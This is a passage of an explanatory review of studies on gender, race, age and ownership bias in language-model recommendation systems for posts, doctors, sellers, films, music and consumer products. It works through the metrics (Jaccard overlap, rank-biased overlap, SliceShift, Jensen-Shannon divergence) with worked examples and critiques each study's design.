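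The objective strongly affected the size of the gaps. The average gap across all groups was 1.0 to 1.4 points for generally interesting, popular or engaging posts, 2.6 for informative ones and 3.1 for controversial ones. Men had almost no advantage when the researchers asked for popular or engaging posts, but an 11.5-point advantage when they asked for controversial ones. GPT-4o Mini favoured women's posts when asked for popular or engaging ones, but men's when asked for controversial ones. A company could therefore unintentionally create or remove a gap between groups by changing one sentence of its prompt.

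### Likes and follower counts

When the models were shown likes and retweets, they used them. Likes then explained 2.3% of the variation in the choices, about half as much as topic did, up from 0.3% with text alone. The mean follower count of the chosen authors rose from about 57,000 to 116,000, compared with 14,385 for the whole pool. This did not require showing the models follower counts, because accounts with many followers also get more likes.

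The rise in the mean is a poor guide to ordinary authors, whose median follower count was 133. Each condition had 1,000 chosen posts, so six more from an account with ten million followers would raise the mean by 60,000.

The changes in the demographic gaps are better evidence that engagement counts amplify inequality. Most groups' existing advantages and disadvantages grew when the models were given all the information instead of text alone. The advantage of authors in the highest income bracket grew from 3.7 to 6.8 points, and the disadvantage of those whose education ended with high school grew from 3.2 to 5.7. However, older authors lost part of their advantage once the models were given platform data, and the gap for Black authors barely changed, from 2.1 to 2.4 points.

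### Why stated identity added little

For five of the six objectives, telling the models who had written each post changed the results less than either the post's content or platform data did. For controversial posts, content accounted for 72% of the total shift, platform data for 15% and stated identity for 13%. For engaging posts, the figures were 29%, 58% and 13%. The exception was informative posts, where identity contributed slightly more than platform data.

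One likely reason is that the models already had the text and the engagement counts. A model that favors news already ranks older authors higher, so adding their age gives no further reason to move them up. The task may also have mattered, since a post's power to inform or provoke does not obviously depend on its author's income or marital status. Training against stereotyping could also have contributed. In a separate test, GPT-4o Mini and Gemini declined to guess authors' characteristics for 76% to 99% of posts, depending on the characteristic.

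The experiment can't separate these explanations, because Pagan and colleagues never gave the models the text and the author's identity without the platform data. Identity might have had a larger effect in that condition. The reported changes are also averages over the three models, so opposite shifts in different models could cancel out.

Claude did answer most of the guessing questions, and its guesses suggest that the gaps in the text-only condition did not depend on it recognising an author's demographic group. It named the author's race correctly 79% of the time, no better than answering "White" for everyone, and it identified only 17% of the Black authors. Pagan and colleagues caution that a model may still use information about identity that it does not report.

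### The same routes in a shop

No published experiment appears to have tested whether language-model recommenders give women-owned, minority-owned or immigrant-owned shops less exposure than comparable rivals. This could happen through the three routes, but in retail these are only hypotheses.

Listing style is the counterpart of content. A model might favor products with long descriptions in polished English, which sellers working in a second language may write less often. Allouah and colleagues found that rewording a product's title can change how often an agent buys it, but they did not study who had written the listings.

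Review counts correspond to likes. Sellers who received little exposure in the past have fewer reviews, so a group with many such sellers would lose places in the recommendations even if the model had no information about the owners. In *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (2026), a model that scored freelancers gave the least weight to sociodemographic features. It gave some of its strongest penalties to freelancers with no previous activity on the platform, which would disadvantage any group that had joined recently.

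A shop's stated ownership, such as a line describing it as a Black-owned family business, corresponds to the survey answers. Disclosure had a small effect on posts, but this may not hold for shops, because sellers usually state their ownership to attract customers, and some shoppers ask for it.

### Tests that changed a provider's name

The closest randomised test concerns doctors. Gillani and Baig (2026), in *Whose doctor does the AI recommend?*, had seven models choose among five invented family doctors, so a model with no preference would choose each doctor 20% of the time. Six were small open models and the seventh was GPT-4o-mini. The researchers randomised the doctors' ratings, fees, review counts and other details, and used names to suggest gender and ethnicity.

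Women's names raised the chance of a recommendation by 2.5 percentage points. Compared with names that suggested a white doctor, Black names raised it by 1.3 points, Hispanic names by 2.8 and South Asian names by 2.9. East Asian names made no significant difference. Gender and ethnicity almost never appeared in the models' reasons. However, individual names within the same group also had different effects, so some of these differences may come from the particular names rather than the groups.

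Having 400 reviews instead of 12 added 8.4 points, more than three times the effect of a woman's name. Suppose every male doctor had 400 reviews, while half the women had 400 and half had 12. On average, the women would lose 4.2 points through reviews and gain 2.5 through their names, leaving them 1.7 points behind the men even though the models favoured women when everything else was equal.

Gillani and Baig also tested four Claude models, including Claude Fable 5, on 50 of the choices. Three of the four chose doctors with Black names about as often as those with white names, and the fourth chose them less often. All four favoured East Asian names. Since every model saw the same 50 choices, a chance imbalance in the doctors' ratings or fees could have produced the same pattern in all of them.

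Private sellers' names have also affected the prices that models suggest paying them. Salinas, Haim and Nyarko (2024), in *What's in a Name?*, asked an early version of GPT-4 what to offer for a used bicycle, a car or a house. When the prompt gave no details about the item, the model suggested lower offers for bicycles and cars if the seller had a name common among Black Americans, and lower offers for all three if the seller had a woman's name. In Stanford HAI's *Why Large Language Models Like ChatGPT Treat Black- and White-Sounding Names Differently*, Nyarko gives an example in which the offers were $150 for white-sounding names and $75 for Black-sounding ones.

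Adding an estimated market value to the prompt made the offers almost identical. Ordinary shop listings state a price, so this kind of bias matters more in second-hand markets, where buyers negotiate. The test also did not measure whether the model would recommend one seller over another.

### Foreign brands

More direct evidence exists on foreign companies, though only on large ones. In *Auditing Preferences for Brands and Cultures in LLMs*, Rienecker, Mpofu and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 for recommendations in March 2025, using 207 English questions on each of ten topics. Among the first five recommendations in each answer, they counted the companies headquartered in the United States, in Europe and in Asia.

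For running shoes, GPT-4o named American brands about 4.4 times as often as European ones and 7.2 times as often as Asian ones. The researchers counted four American, three European and three Asian brands among the ten leading brands worldwide. DeepSeek, a Chinese model, named American shoes about nine times as often as Asian ones. For smartphones, however, GPT-4o named Asian products slightly more often than American ones.

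Counting leading brands is a crude benchmark, because one company may sell far more than another on the same list. Rienecker and colleagues also excluded companies that appeared in fewer than 5% of answers, which removed most small foreign sellers. Asking in English may have added to the American advantage. *The Language of the Question Selects the Market* (2026) reports that English questions favour global suppliers, while the same question in the local language brought up a local supplier in every run.

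### What a test of sellers would have to measure

Researchers could repeat the experiment of Pagan and colleagues with several hundred sellers of similar goods who had reported their own gender, ethnicity and country of origin. They would need each seller's listing text, reviews, ratings and prices. A model would choose from the listings alone, then with review counts added, then with stated ownership added as well. Researchers should also test ownership without review counts, a combination missing from the experiment with posts.

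They would also need a measure of quality that depends less on past exposure, such as return rates or blind product tests. Without one, they could not tell whether a group lost places because of its sellers' writing style and short sales records or because shoppers would have liked its goods less.

Researchers could isolate the effect of identity by changing only the owner's name or the ownership statement in otherwise identical listings. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test at Microsoft, changing only the retailer's name in 2,000 real retail adverts, in *A Systematic Investigation of Bias in Large Language Models for Advertising Relevance*. GPT-4o rated the adverts "bad" 0.5 to 2 percentage points less often with a large, widely recognised retailer's name than with any of five others.

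But the adverts did better still with their original names, perhaps because a retailer's name suggests what it sells. Stating who owns the business would usually avoid that problem. If the researchers used owners' names instead, they would need many for each group, so that a few unusual names could not determine the result.

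## Adding a shopper's gender or age to an unchanged history

Many shops know a customer's gender and age. If their software adds these to the prompt above the purchase history, the model may change its recommendations even though the purchases are the same. Researchers measure this with paired tests that add an identity cue and leave the history unchanged. The main studies use films and music because the standard datasets for these record users' gender and age. Researchers have improved the design since 2023, mostly because earlier versions could not rule out explanations other than bias for a changed list.

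### Comparing each group's list with a neutral one

*Is ChatGPT Fair for Recommendation?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced the FaiRLLM benchmark, an early form of the test that did not include histories. In the neutral request, the user claimed to be a fan of a named singer or film director and asked for 20 songs or films. The other version added an attribute, for example by describing the user as a female fan. The benchmark used 500 singers, 500 directors and eight attributes. Zhang and colleagues set ChatGPT to always choose the most probable next word, which removes most of the random variation between runs.

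They compared the lists in three ways. Suppose the neutral list is A, B, C, D and the list with the attribute is A, C, B, E. Jaccard similarity, the overlap measure from earlier sections, is 3/5, or 0.60. A weighted version assigns 4, 3, 2 and 1 points to the items in the second list, in order, and calculates the share of points that belong to items also in the neutral list, which is (4 + 3 + 2)/10, or 0.90. A pairwise version checks whether each pair of items in the second list has the same order in the neutral list, treating missing items as ranked last. Only C and B are reversed, so the result is 5/6, or 0.83.

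Zhang and colleagues then averaged the similarity for each group and measured how far the groups differed:

range = highest group average − lowest group average

spread = √(mean of (group average − mean of all group averages)²)

The paper calls the spread a variance, but it is a standard deviation. If three groups average 0.70, 0.60 and 0.50, the range is 0.20 and the spread is 0.08.

By this definition, a model is unfair if the groups' lists change by different amounts. If adding "male" barely alters the list and adding "female" alters it a lot, the neutral list was already close to what the model recommends to men. Women who don't mention their gender then get recommendations aimed at men. The range fails to capture change common to all groups. If men's and women's lists both have an overlap of 0.10 with the neutral list, the range is zero, although the cue has replaced most of the items.

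The table shows the results for Jaccard similarity. (The published scores for the weighted version, about 0.25 for songs, cannot come from the printed formula, by which two lists that share 17 of 20 songs would score at least 0.73.)

| Attribute | Songs, lowest to highest overlap | Range | Films, lowest to highest overlap | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.762–0.780 | 0.018 | 0.459–0.545 | 0.087 |
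| Age | 0.774–0.788 | 0.014 | 0.512–0.541 | 0.029 |
| Race | 0.737–0.754 | 0.017 | 0.325–0.491 | 0.166 |
| Religion | 0.650–0.706 | 0.055 | 0.341–0.406 | 0.065 |
| Country | 0.745–0.792 | 0.048 | 0.380–0.573 | 0.193 |

For songs, the results differed little by gender or age. For films, an overlap of 0.459 means the two lists share roughly 13 of 20 titles, and 0.545 means roughly 14. Race and country had larger effects. The lists shared about 10 films for the most affected racial group and 13 for the least affected.

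### Whether the changed list is worse

A list that differs from the neutral one may suit the user just as well, or better. FaiRLLM can't test this, because its only information about a user's taste is the name of one singer or director. *Unveiling and Mitigating Bias in Large Language Model Recommendations* (Das and Sakib, 2024) has the same problem, because its prompts request films, songs and books for invented people who have a name, age and job but no history.

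In *CFaiRLLM*, Deldjoo and Di Noia (2024) made this objection to Zhang and colleagues and added the records of real users, 150 from MovieLens 1M and 150 from Last.fm 1K, a record of what people listened to. Each prompt gave the user's favourite genres and ten items from the earlier part of the user's history. The later part served as evidence of what the user liked.

They give the example of an invented woman who likes comedies and action films. When the prompt includes her gender, most of the recommended films change, but the new list has as many films she likes as the neutral list, so they consider it fair. When the prompt calls her a teenage girl, the list stays close to the neutral one but loses both of the films she likes. FaiRLLM's comparison would rate the second list as fairer, although it serves her worse.

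Their measure does not quite match this idea. They removed from both lists everything the user had not liked in the later data, then calculated the overlap between the remaining items. If the neutral list contains two films she likes and the list with the cue contains two other films she likes, she benefits equally from both, but the overlap is zero.

When the prompt contained users' top-rated films, the full lists' overlap with the neutral list was 0.676 for men and 0.613 for women. Among films the users actually liked, the overlap was also very small, at 0.068 for men and 0.053 for women. Deldjoo and Di Noia conclude that unfairness is lower when true preferences are considered, because the gap between the sexes shrank from 0.064 to 0.015. However, the gap grew from 9% to 22% of the men's figure. There were too few hits to be confident in either reading.

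The gaps were also largest when the prompt stated both gender and age. This effect may be real, but it is partly expected by chance. Combining the attributes divides 150 users into six groups, and the gap between the highest and lowest of six noisy averages tends to be larger than the gap between two.

A more basic problem is that neither study measured how much a list changes when the wording changes but the identity doesn't. This also matters for interpreting *HALF* (Mekky, El Herraoui and colleagues, 2025), which applied the CFaiRLLM procedure to newer models and 400 MovieLens users. When the prompt stated a gender, ethnicity and age, the average overlap with the neutral list was 0.50 for GPT-4.1, 0.48 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 0.23 for o4-mini, a reasoning model. Mekky and colleagues interpret low overlap as a sign that demographic cues rather than preferences shaped the recommendations,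 but o4-mini may produce a different list whenever anything in the prompt changes.

### One added sentence and three rewordings

Gan and Dong (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Identity-Cue Preference Drift in LLM-based Recommender Systems*, added the missing control. Their method, PromptShift, used the same two datasets as CFaiRLLM, with up to 600 users from each. Each user's prompts all contained the same 25 films or songs from that user's history, in the same order, and asked for 30 new ones. On MovieLens, a film counted as liked if the user rated it 4 or 5. On Last.fm, a song counted as liked if the listener had played it at least twice and more often than their median song.

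The version with the cue has one extra sentence, such as "The user's profile: gender is female." Other versions give an age group (young adult, middle-aged or older) or both attributes. The added sentence contains no instruction to use this information.

For comparison, Gan and Dong reworded the instruction in three ways without mentioning identity: a plain variant, a more formal one, and one that asks the model to infer the viewer's preferences first. If the gender or age cue changes the list no more than these rewordings do, the change is not evidence that the model responds to gender or age.

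They measured the size of the change with rank-biased overlap, which gives more weight to the top of the list. For each depth d, one counts how many items the first d places of both lists share, a number called X_d, and divides it by d. The formula combines these shares, with weights that shrink by 10% at each step:

overlap = (0.1/0.9) × sum over d from 1 to 20 of (X_d/d) × 0.9^d + (X_20/20) × 0.9^20

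The last term assumes that the agreement at depth 20 would continue further down. Gan and Dong call one minus this overlap "drift", which ranges from 0 for identical lists to 1 for lists with nothing in common. Drift is 0.007 if only the 20th item differs and 0.26 if only the first differs, even though the lists share 19 items in both cases. A drift of 0.5 can therefore come from changes to a handful of titles near the top.

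### Whether lists move towards what the group likes

A random reshuffle can produce the same drift as a shift towards romances for women and war films for men. To measure the direction of a shift, Gan and Dong built a table with a row for each item and a column for each group. They divided the number of people in the group who liked the item by the number who liked the group's most popular item, so scores run from 0 to 1. For groups of fewer than 30 people, they blended this score with the item's score among all users. For Last.fm, where most scores were close to zero, they replaced the scores with percentile ranks.

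They then subtracted each item's score among all users from its score in the group. A film that scores 0.55 among women and 0.45 overall gets +0.10, while a blockbuster that scores 0.96 and 0.95 gets +0.01. The average of these differences over a list shows how typical the list is of the group. SliceShift measures direction by subtracting the average for the list based on history alone from the average for the list with the cue.

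For example, SliceShift would be 0.06 if the cue replaced 12 of 20 films that were equally popular among women and everyone else with 12 that scored 0.10 higher among women. A positive value does not show that an individual woman would dislike the new films. Gan and Dong treat it as evidence about the model's behaviour, not about what people in the group prefer.

### The effect beside the paraphrase controls

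The table gives the average drift for the rewordings and for the cues. The figures for the cues combine gender, age and both together.

| Data | Model | Drift from rewording | Drift from cue | Difference | SliceShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Films | GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.495 | 0.571 | 0.076 | 0.060 |
| Films | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.464 | 0.526 | 0.062 | 0.055 |
| Films | Qwen3-8B | 0.452 | 0.522 | 0.070 | 0.058 |
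| Music | GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.611 | 0.638 | 0.027 | 0.068 |
| Music | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.583 | 0.616 | 0.033 | 0.061 |
| Music | Qwen3-8B | 0.576 | 0.624 | 0.049 | 0.065 |

Rewording the instruction changed the lists a great deal. Adding a gender or age cue changed them more than rewording did in all six comparisons, but only by 13% to 15% for films and 4% to 8% for music. For GPT-5.6 Terra, the cue produced a drift of 0.571 and an innocuous rewording produced 0.495. Without the rewordings, one might have attributed the whole 0.571 to gender and age. The older results from FaiRLLM and CFaiRLLM have no such baseline, so much of the change they report may be what any small change to the prompt would produce.

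The consistent direction of the shift is stronger evidence of stereotyping than the extra drift. In all six cases, the cue moved the lists towards items that were more popular in the stated group than among users in general. But Gan and Dong did not report SliceShift for the rewordings, so it is unclear whether this movement is specific to identity. Some of it could come from a general move towards popular items. Each column of the table is scaled to the group's own favourite, so if that favourite has a smaller lead over other items than the overall favourite has, popular items will generally score higher in the group's column.

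They also published no significance tests and no separate results for gender and age, or for men and women. A reader therefore can't tell whether one attribute accounts for most of the effect.

The controls do not fully match the cue either, since they rephrase an instruction while the cue adds a sentence. *Compared to What?* (2026) recommends paraphrases that change about as much text as the cue does, and also tests a fixed extra sentence as a baseline. The choice of baseline can change the result. In a retest of a medical triage study, 14 of 24 effects of gender or writing style were larger than random variation between runs, but 12 of those 14 disappeared when compared with matched paraphrases. A useful extra control for PromptShift would be an irrelevant profile sentence as long as the cue, such as one about the user's account settings.

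The cue may affect fine-tuned models less. Goksu, Yilmaz and Gunduz Oguducu (2026), in *Preprocessing Choices in Fine-Tuning Data Matter*, fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on MovieLens 1M and compared lists of ten films with and without a stated gender or age. The Jaccard overlap was 0.83 for gender and 0.82 for age, or about nine shared films out of ten. Rewording the request changed the lists more, with an overlap of 0.75, but the comparison is loose because that test used a version of the model trained on differently formatted titles.

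The training examples may explain the difference from PromptShift. Goksu and colleagues trained their model to predict films from a history, using nearly 100,000 examples. None of the examples mentioned gender or age, so this training did not teach the model to change its predictions in response to a sentence stating either.

### A reranker that pushes down the group's favourites

Gan and Dong also tried to correct the lists without retraining the models. Their reranker selects 20 of the 30 candidates that the model wrote when the prompt included the cue.

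First, the reranker looks up how popular each candidate is in the user's group. It then calculates how mainstream the user's history is by averaging the group popularity of its 25 items. If a woman has mostly liked films that many other women like, popular recommendations probably suit her, so the reranker should leave them in place. It should intervene more if her taste is unusual.

A weight between 0.5 and 0.9 determines how far the reranker trusts the model's original order:

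weight = 0.7 + 0.2 × (user's history score − average history score) / average history score

Next, each candidate gets a score for its original position, which falls steeply at first and reaches 0.2 for the 30th candidate:

position score = 0.2 + 0.8 × (0.9^position − 0.9^30) / (1 − 0.9^30)

The final score combines position with unpopularity in the group:

final score = weight × position score + (1 − weight) × (1 − group popularity)

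The first five candidates keep their places. The reranker sorts the other 25 by their final scores and cuts the list off after 20 items.

Suppose the average history score is 0.40. One woman's history scores 0.30, which gives a weight of 0.65, and another's scores 0.60, which gives 0.80. The model has recommended the same two films to both of them:

| User | Film ranked 10th, group popularity 0.80 | Film ranked 22nd, group popularity 0.10 |
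|---|---|---|
| Unusual taste (weight 0.65) | 0.37 | 0.48 |
| Mainstream taste (weight 0.80) | 0.40 | 0.38 |

For the first woman, the obscure film overtakes the popular one and may enter the list. For the second, the original order stands.

Across the six combinations of model and dataset, average SliceShift fell from 0.0612 to 0.0230 (62.42%). Average drift fell only from 0.583 to 0.542, still slightly above the 0.530 for rewording. The lists remained quite different from those based on history alone, but they shifted less towards the group's favourites.

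When Gan and Dong penalised popularity among all users with a fixed weight, SliceShift rose slightly to 0.0650 and the hit rate fell from 84% to 74%. Penalising group popularity with a fixed weight lowered SliceShift to 0.0480. The full method adds both the personal weight and the five protected places, so we can't tell from this comparison which of the two caused the further drop.

The reranker penalises items for being popular within the group, whereas SliceShift compares their popularity in the group with their popularity among everyone else. So a blockbuster that men and women like equally loses more points than a moderately popular film that appeals mainly to women. This may help little-known items, but that is a different aim from removing a stereotype.

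### What the correction costs in accuracy

NDCG, which gives credit for every hit and more for hits near the top, was the only accuracy measure that got worse on average. It fell by about 2%, from 0.4957 to 0.4866. Some models changed more on music, where NDCG fell by about 10% for both GPT-5.6 Terra and Qwen3-8B and rose by 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

The hit rate rose from 84% to 88%. Mean reciprocal rank, which averages one divided by the position of each user's first hit, rose from 0.478 to 0.503. But one of the figures behind that average is impossible under the procedure described. The reranker cannot move the first five items, so it can raise the score only of users whose first hit comes later or who have no hit, and by at most 1/6, when it puts a hit in sixth place. For Qwen3-8B on music, which started at 0.425, the greatest possible gain is (1 − 0.425)/6, or 0.096, but the published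 gain is 0.111. The claim that the reranker improves accuracy deserves some caution until someone explains the discrepancy.

### Deleting the cue instead

The reranker needs the user's gender or age to select the right column of the popularity table. A shop that has this information could instead leave it out of the prompt. The result would be the list based on history alone, which has zero drift and zero SliceShift by definition, because Gan and Dong compare every other list with it. By their measures, leaving out the cue removes its whole effect, while the reranker removes about three-fifths of the movement towards group-typical items.

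Gan and Dong do not report how accurate the history-only list is, so their results don't show whether deleting the gender or age cue would reduce accuracy. If the history-only list scored as many hits as the reranked list, there would be little reason to include the cue and then correct for it, but if the cue improved accuracy, a shop might want to keep it. The cue is most likely to help with a new customer who has no history, since a stated age may be most of the information the model has. It might also help with clothing, although a shop could ask for a size or a department directly.

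Some elaborate corrections do no better than simple ones. *Reproducing FACTER* (Miró López-Feliu, van Loo and colleagues, 2026) re-implemented a method that monitors recommendations and adds a rule to the prompt when it detects a repeated bias pattern, such as recommending romances to women. The study measured the distance between recommendations before and after changing a user's stated gender, age and occupation. With Llama-3-8B ranking 40 MovieLens films, the distance was 0.533 without any fairness instruction, 0.534 with a fixed instruction and 0.553 with the full method. Neither the fixed instruction nor the added rules stopped the attributes from affecting the recommendations, whereas deleting the attributes would have made the distance zero.

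Deldjoo and Di Noia doubt that deleting gender or age would be enough, because the history still contains proxies, like Ruth's large-print crossword book. It is uncertain how much models infer from them. In *ITDR* (2025), several language models guessed the gender of MovieLens 1M users from their histories correctly 71% to 75% of the time. Always guessing "male" would do about as well, since 72% of the MovieLens users in the experiment by Goksu and colleagues were men. *UP5* (2023) reports that asking an earlier language-model recommender directly about users' attributes gave answers no better than chance. These results don't rule out an indirect effect, because a model that can't identify a user's gender may still respond to patterns that go with it.

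A better test of deleting gender and age from the prompt is whether the lists then serve men and women equally well. In Goksu and colleagues' experiment, about 12.5% of users got a hit when the prompt stated neither, and the rates for men and women differed by 0.45 percentage points. With 1,375 women in the test, chance alone could produce a gap of one or two points. Rebalancing the training data so that half the examples came from women did not help. The gap widened to 1.21 points, also within the range of chance, and the overall hit rate fell to 11.3%.

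## Gender and race in recommendations of everyday goods

Studies of film and song recommendations give limited evidence of how models treat shoppers, because manufacturers design and advertise many everyday goods for one sex or for particular types of hair and skin. Researchers have begun to test recommendations of such goods, but with weaker controls than Gan and Dong used for films and music. Several of these tests give the model the shopper's identity but no purchase history, which makes it hard to tell a stereotype from a reasonable guess.

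Suppose a shop sells only two gifts, a candle and a tool set. Among women, 55% prefer the candle and 45% the tool set, and among men the percentages are reversed. A model given only the customer's sex that always picks the likelier gift will offer every woman the candle and every man the tool set. The model's estimates of both group averages are correct, yet it turns a 10-point difference in taste into a 100-point difference in recommendations. It also serves the sexes equally well, since 55% of each get the gift they prefer.

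A model can stereotype people by treating everyone in a group as its typical member, without being wrong about the group or serving one group worse than another. Researchers need to know what each group buys to detect whether a model exaggerates the group's tendencies, and they need a measure of benefit, such as the hit rate, to detect whether it serves one group worse.

### Ten products for each race and gender

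In *Gender and Race Bias in Consumer Product Recommendations by Large Language Models*, Xu, Potka and Thomo (2026) asked GPT-4o to recommend ten consumer products for each of 15 groups. Each group combined a race (Asian, Black, Latino, Middle Eastern or white) with a gender (man, woman or nonbinary). They made each request 15 times, which gave 225 lists. They told the model not to use brand names and to write two sentences on each product, including why people in the group would need it.

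The instruction to explain why the group would need the product probably enlarged the differences, because it favors products with a group-specific explanation, such as hair oil for Black women, over products like a kettle. Few shoppers phrase a request this way, so the experiment is better evidence of GPT-4o's associations than of how often they would affect an ordinary request.

Xu and colleagues compared the lists with three methods. The marked-words method looks for words that are unusually common in one group's lists compared with those of a reference group (white people or men). In their illustration, "rice" makes up 14 of the 28 words for Asian women and none of the 12 for white men. The method adds a small amount to each count, so that a zero does not make the ratio infinite. The odds of "rice" are then 14.35 to 14.65, or 0.98, for Asian women and 0.35 to 12.65, or 0.028, for white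 men. The natural logarithm of the ratio between these odds is 3.57. Dividing it by its standard error of 1.75 gives a z-score of 2.03, just above the threshold of 1.96 for statistical significance. (The paper miscounts the words and gets 2.28.)

The table lists up to five of the strongest words for each group in the real data.

| Group | Distinctive words in product names |
|---|---|
| Black | body, oil, hair, beard, lotion |
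| Asian | cream, BB, tea, sheet, green |
| Middle Eastern | traditional, air, purifier, perfume, smartphone |
| Latino | none |
| White | headphones, noise-cancelling, bottle, reusable, smartwatch |
| Nonbinary | inclusive, reusable, gender-neutral, products, bottle |
| Women | none |
| Men | electric, shaver, smartwatch, tracker, maker |

"BB" refers to BB cream, a tinted moisturiser. The paper's discussion assigns headphones and smartwatches to women and reports no distinctive words for men, but its results list headphones and smartwatches under white people.

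Many of the scores are only just significant. Five of the eight words for Asian shoppers, including "rice", have z-scores between 2.0 and 2.2, and testing several hundred words at this threshold would normally produce a few false positives. But chance is unlikely to explain the whole table, because the words combine to name recognisable products such as sheet masks and green tea.

The second method was a support vector machine, a program that learns a weight for each word and uses the weights to decide which group a text belongs to. Xu and colleagues first deleted words such as "she" and "Asian". The program still identified race with 98% accuracy and gender with 70%, compared with about 50% for guessing.

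High accuracy shows that the texts differ consistently, but they may not differ much. If nine of the ten products were always the same and the tenth was always hair oil for one group and headphones for the other, the program could identify the group every time. The program also had the explanations, so a phrase in them could reveal the group even when the products matched.

### Jensen-Shannon divergence

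The third method, Jensen-Shannon divergence, measures how far apart two sets of word frequencies are. If P(w) and Q(w) are a word's shares of the text in two groups' lists, and M(w) is the average of the two, then:

divergence = ½ × sum of P(w) × log2(P(w)/M(w)) + ½ × sum of Q(w) × log2(Q(w)/M(w))

With logarithms to base 2, the result is 0 when the frequencies are identical and 1 when the groups have no words in common. Suppose the lists for two groups contain only three words:

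| Word | Share in group A | Share in group B | Average | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| hair | 60% | 20% | 40% | 0.0755 |
| speaker | 20% | 60% | 40% | 0.0755 |
| bottle | 20% | 20% | 20% | 0 |

"Hair" contributes ½ × (0.6 × log2(1.5) + 0.2 × log2(0.5)), or 0.0755, to the divergence. "Speaker" contributes the same amount, for a total of 0.151.

Xu and colleagues used the method to rank words by their contribution. The leading words for Black people compared with white people again included "body", "oil" and "hair". For Latino people, they included "hair", "gel" and "cultural". The leading words for women included "rug", "fragrance" and "attire", and those for men included "mat", "sneakers" and "professional".

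These rankings can mislead because some words will always come first, however small the difference between groups. If "hair" and "speaker" in the example had shares of 41% and 39% in one group and 39% and 41% in the other, the divergence would fall to about 0.0004, but each word would still account for half of it. The marked-words method found nothing distinctive for women or for Latino people, so the rankings for these groups may be mostly noise. Splitting the 15 lists for a single group into two parts and measuring the divergence between them would help check this.

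None of the three methods uses data on what people buy. Some Black shoppers may welcome suggestions for hair products, while others may be offered lotion when they want headphones. Xu and colleagues call the differences bias because they could narrow the range of goods a group sees. That concern is reasonable, but their design cannot show whether the models exaggerate real differences in what groups buy or serve some groups worse.

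### New users with no history

Xu and colleagues also had no neutral list for comparison. Andre, Dyer and colleagues (2025) included one in *Revealing Potential Biases in LLM-Based Recommender Systems in the Cold Start Setting*, although they tested films, songs and colleges, not products. In a "cold start", the recommender has little or no information about a new user. The researchers gave small open models a catalogue of 500 items and asked for the best 20 for a user described only as, for example, "a girl" or "a German". The neutral request left out the description.

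They then counted the action films that the model Gemma 3 4B recommended, averaged over five runs:

| User | Share of action films | Number in a list of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| A boy | 40.5% | 8.1 |
| No description | 35.0% | 7.0 |
| A male | 32.0% | 6.4 |
| A female | 18.0% | 3.6 |
| A girl | 14.8% | 3.0 |

The neutral list was much closer to the male lists than to the female ones. A woman who does not mention her sex therefore gets about twice as many action films as one who does. Andre and colleagues had no viewing data, so they could not check whether women's interest in action films is half of men's or much closer to men's.

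The same difficulty affects their result on culture. When the user had no description, 91.3% of the films that the larger Gemma 3 12B recommended were Western. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the 500 films in the catalogue, which were the highest-rated titles on the film site IMDb, were Western. The differences between users are easier to interpret because the catalogue stayed the same. The Western share was 48% for a Chinese user and 22% for a Japanese one. For "an African" it was 96%, higher than for a user with no description, so the model did not simply match films to the user's region.

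Some of the differences in the experiment come from the models' mistakes, which count as bias in measures of overlap. On films and songs, the 4-billion-parameter Gemma changed its lists less in response to a description than the 1-billion or 12-billion version did. Andre and colleagues attribute the smallest model's changes partly to trouble following instructions and keeping to the catalogue.

Adding that the user was an action-film fan made Gemma 3 12B's lists more alike across most descriptions of the user, especially for "a girl". Andre and colleagues conclude that a stated preference can outweigh a stereotype. But part of the effect arises because lists of action films all draw on the same small part of the catalogue, so they overlap more whatever the model assumes about girls. Still, the result suggests that a shop could rely less on the gender field by asking new customers what they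 like.

### Guessing a shopper's gender from purchases

A shopper's purchases can be a proxy for gender when the prompt doesn't state it. In 2025, researchers tested how well six models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B, could guess whether a person was male or female from a list of the product categories they had bought. The lists came from real Amazon purchase records of people in the United States who had stated their gender and confirmed that they did not share their accounts. The median record contained 221 purchases, and the researchers excluded records with fewer than 33.

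The models guessed with moderate accuracy, and their explanations relied heavily on stereotypes. Gemma 3 27B mistook one man for a woman because he had bought hair extensions, tooth whitener and skin moisturiser, among other things. About 17% of the men in the dataset had bought products of this kind. In that answer, the model treated books as gender-neutral and cooking as something anyone could enjoy, but in another wrong guess it counted books and drinking cups as evidence of a female buyer.

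The stated reasons for a guess are not always reliable. GPT-4o labelled one shopper male, then cited incontinence pads, skin cleanser and fitted sheets as signs of a woman. The researchers therefore also measured which products went with which guess, using a log odds ratio for each product category. The ratio is positive if the category is more common among buyers labelled female and negative if it is more common among those labelled male. They then repeated the calculation with the buyers' stated genders.

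| Product | Real purchases | GPT-4o's guesses | Llama 3.3's guesses | Claude 3.5's guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bras | 1.63 | 2.01 | 1.62 | 1.48 |
| Medical supplies | −1.21 | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.21 |
| DVD players | 1.83 | −0.88 | −0.90 | −0.47 |
| Vehicle lift kits | 2.28 | −0.79 | −1.04 | −0.45 |

GPT-4o amplified the link between women and bras. If the figures are natural logarithms, 1.63 multiplies the odds by 5.1 and 2.01 multiplies them by 7.5. Llama 3.3 almost exactly matched the real purchases, and Claude slightly understated the link. For the other three products, the models reversed the real difference. They associated car parts and DVD players with men, although women were more likely to buy them in this dataset.

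The ratio of nearly ten to one in favour of women for vehicle lift kits is surprising. A few buyers may account for it, since a category needed only 33 entries to qualify. The published figures may also contain a copying error, because the four strongest male associations in the real purchases have exactly the same values as the four strongest in the guesses of another model, QwQ 32B, although the products differ.

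The overall comparison depends less on single products. The researchers measured the Jaccard overlap between the categories that each model associated with a gender and those associated with that gender in real purchases. For five models, the overlap was 0.57 to 0.62 for men's products and 0.46 to 0.50 for women's. If the lists were equally long, about three-quarters of the men's categories and two-thirds of the women's would match. The models' associations thus had a substantial basis in real purchases but included many errors, which were more common for women's products.

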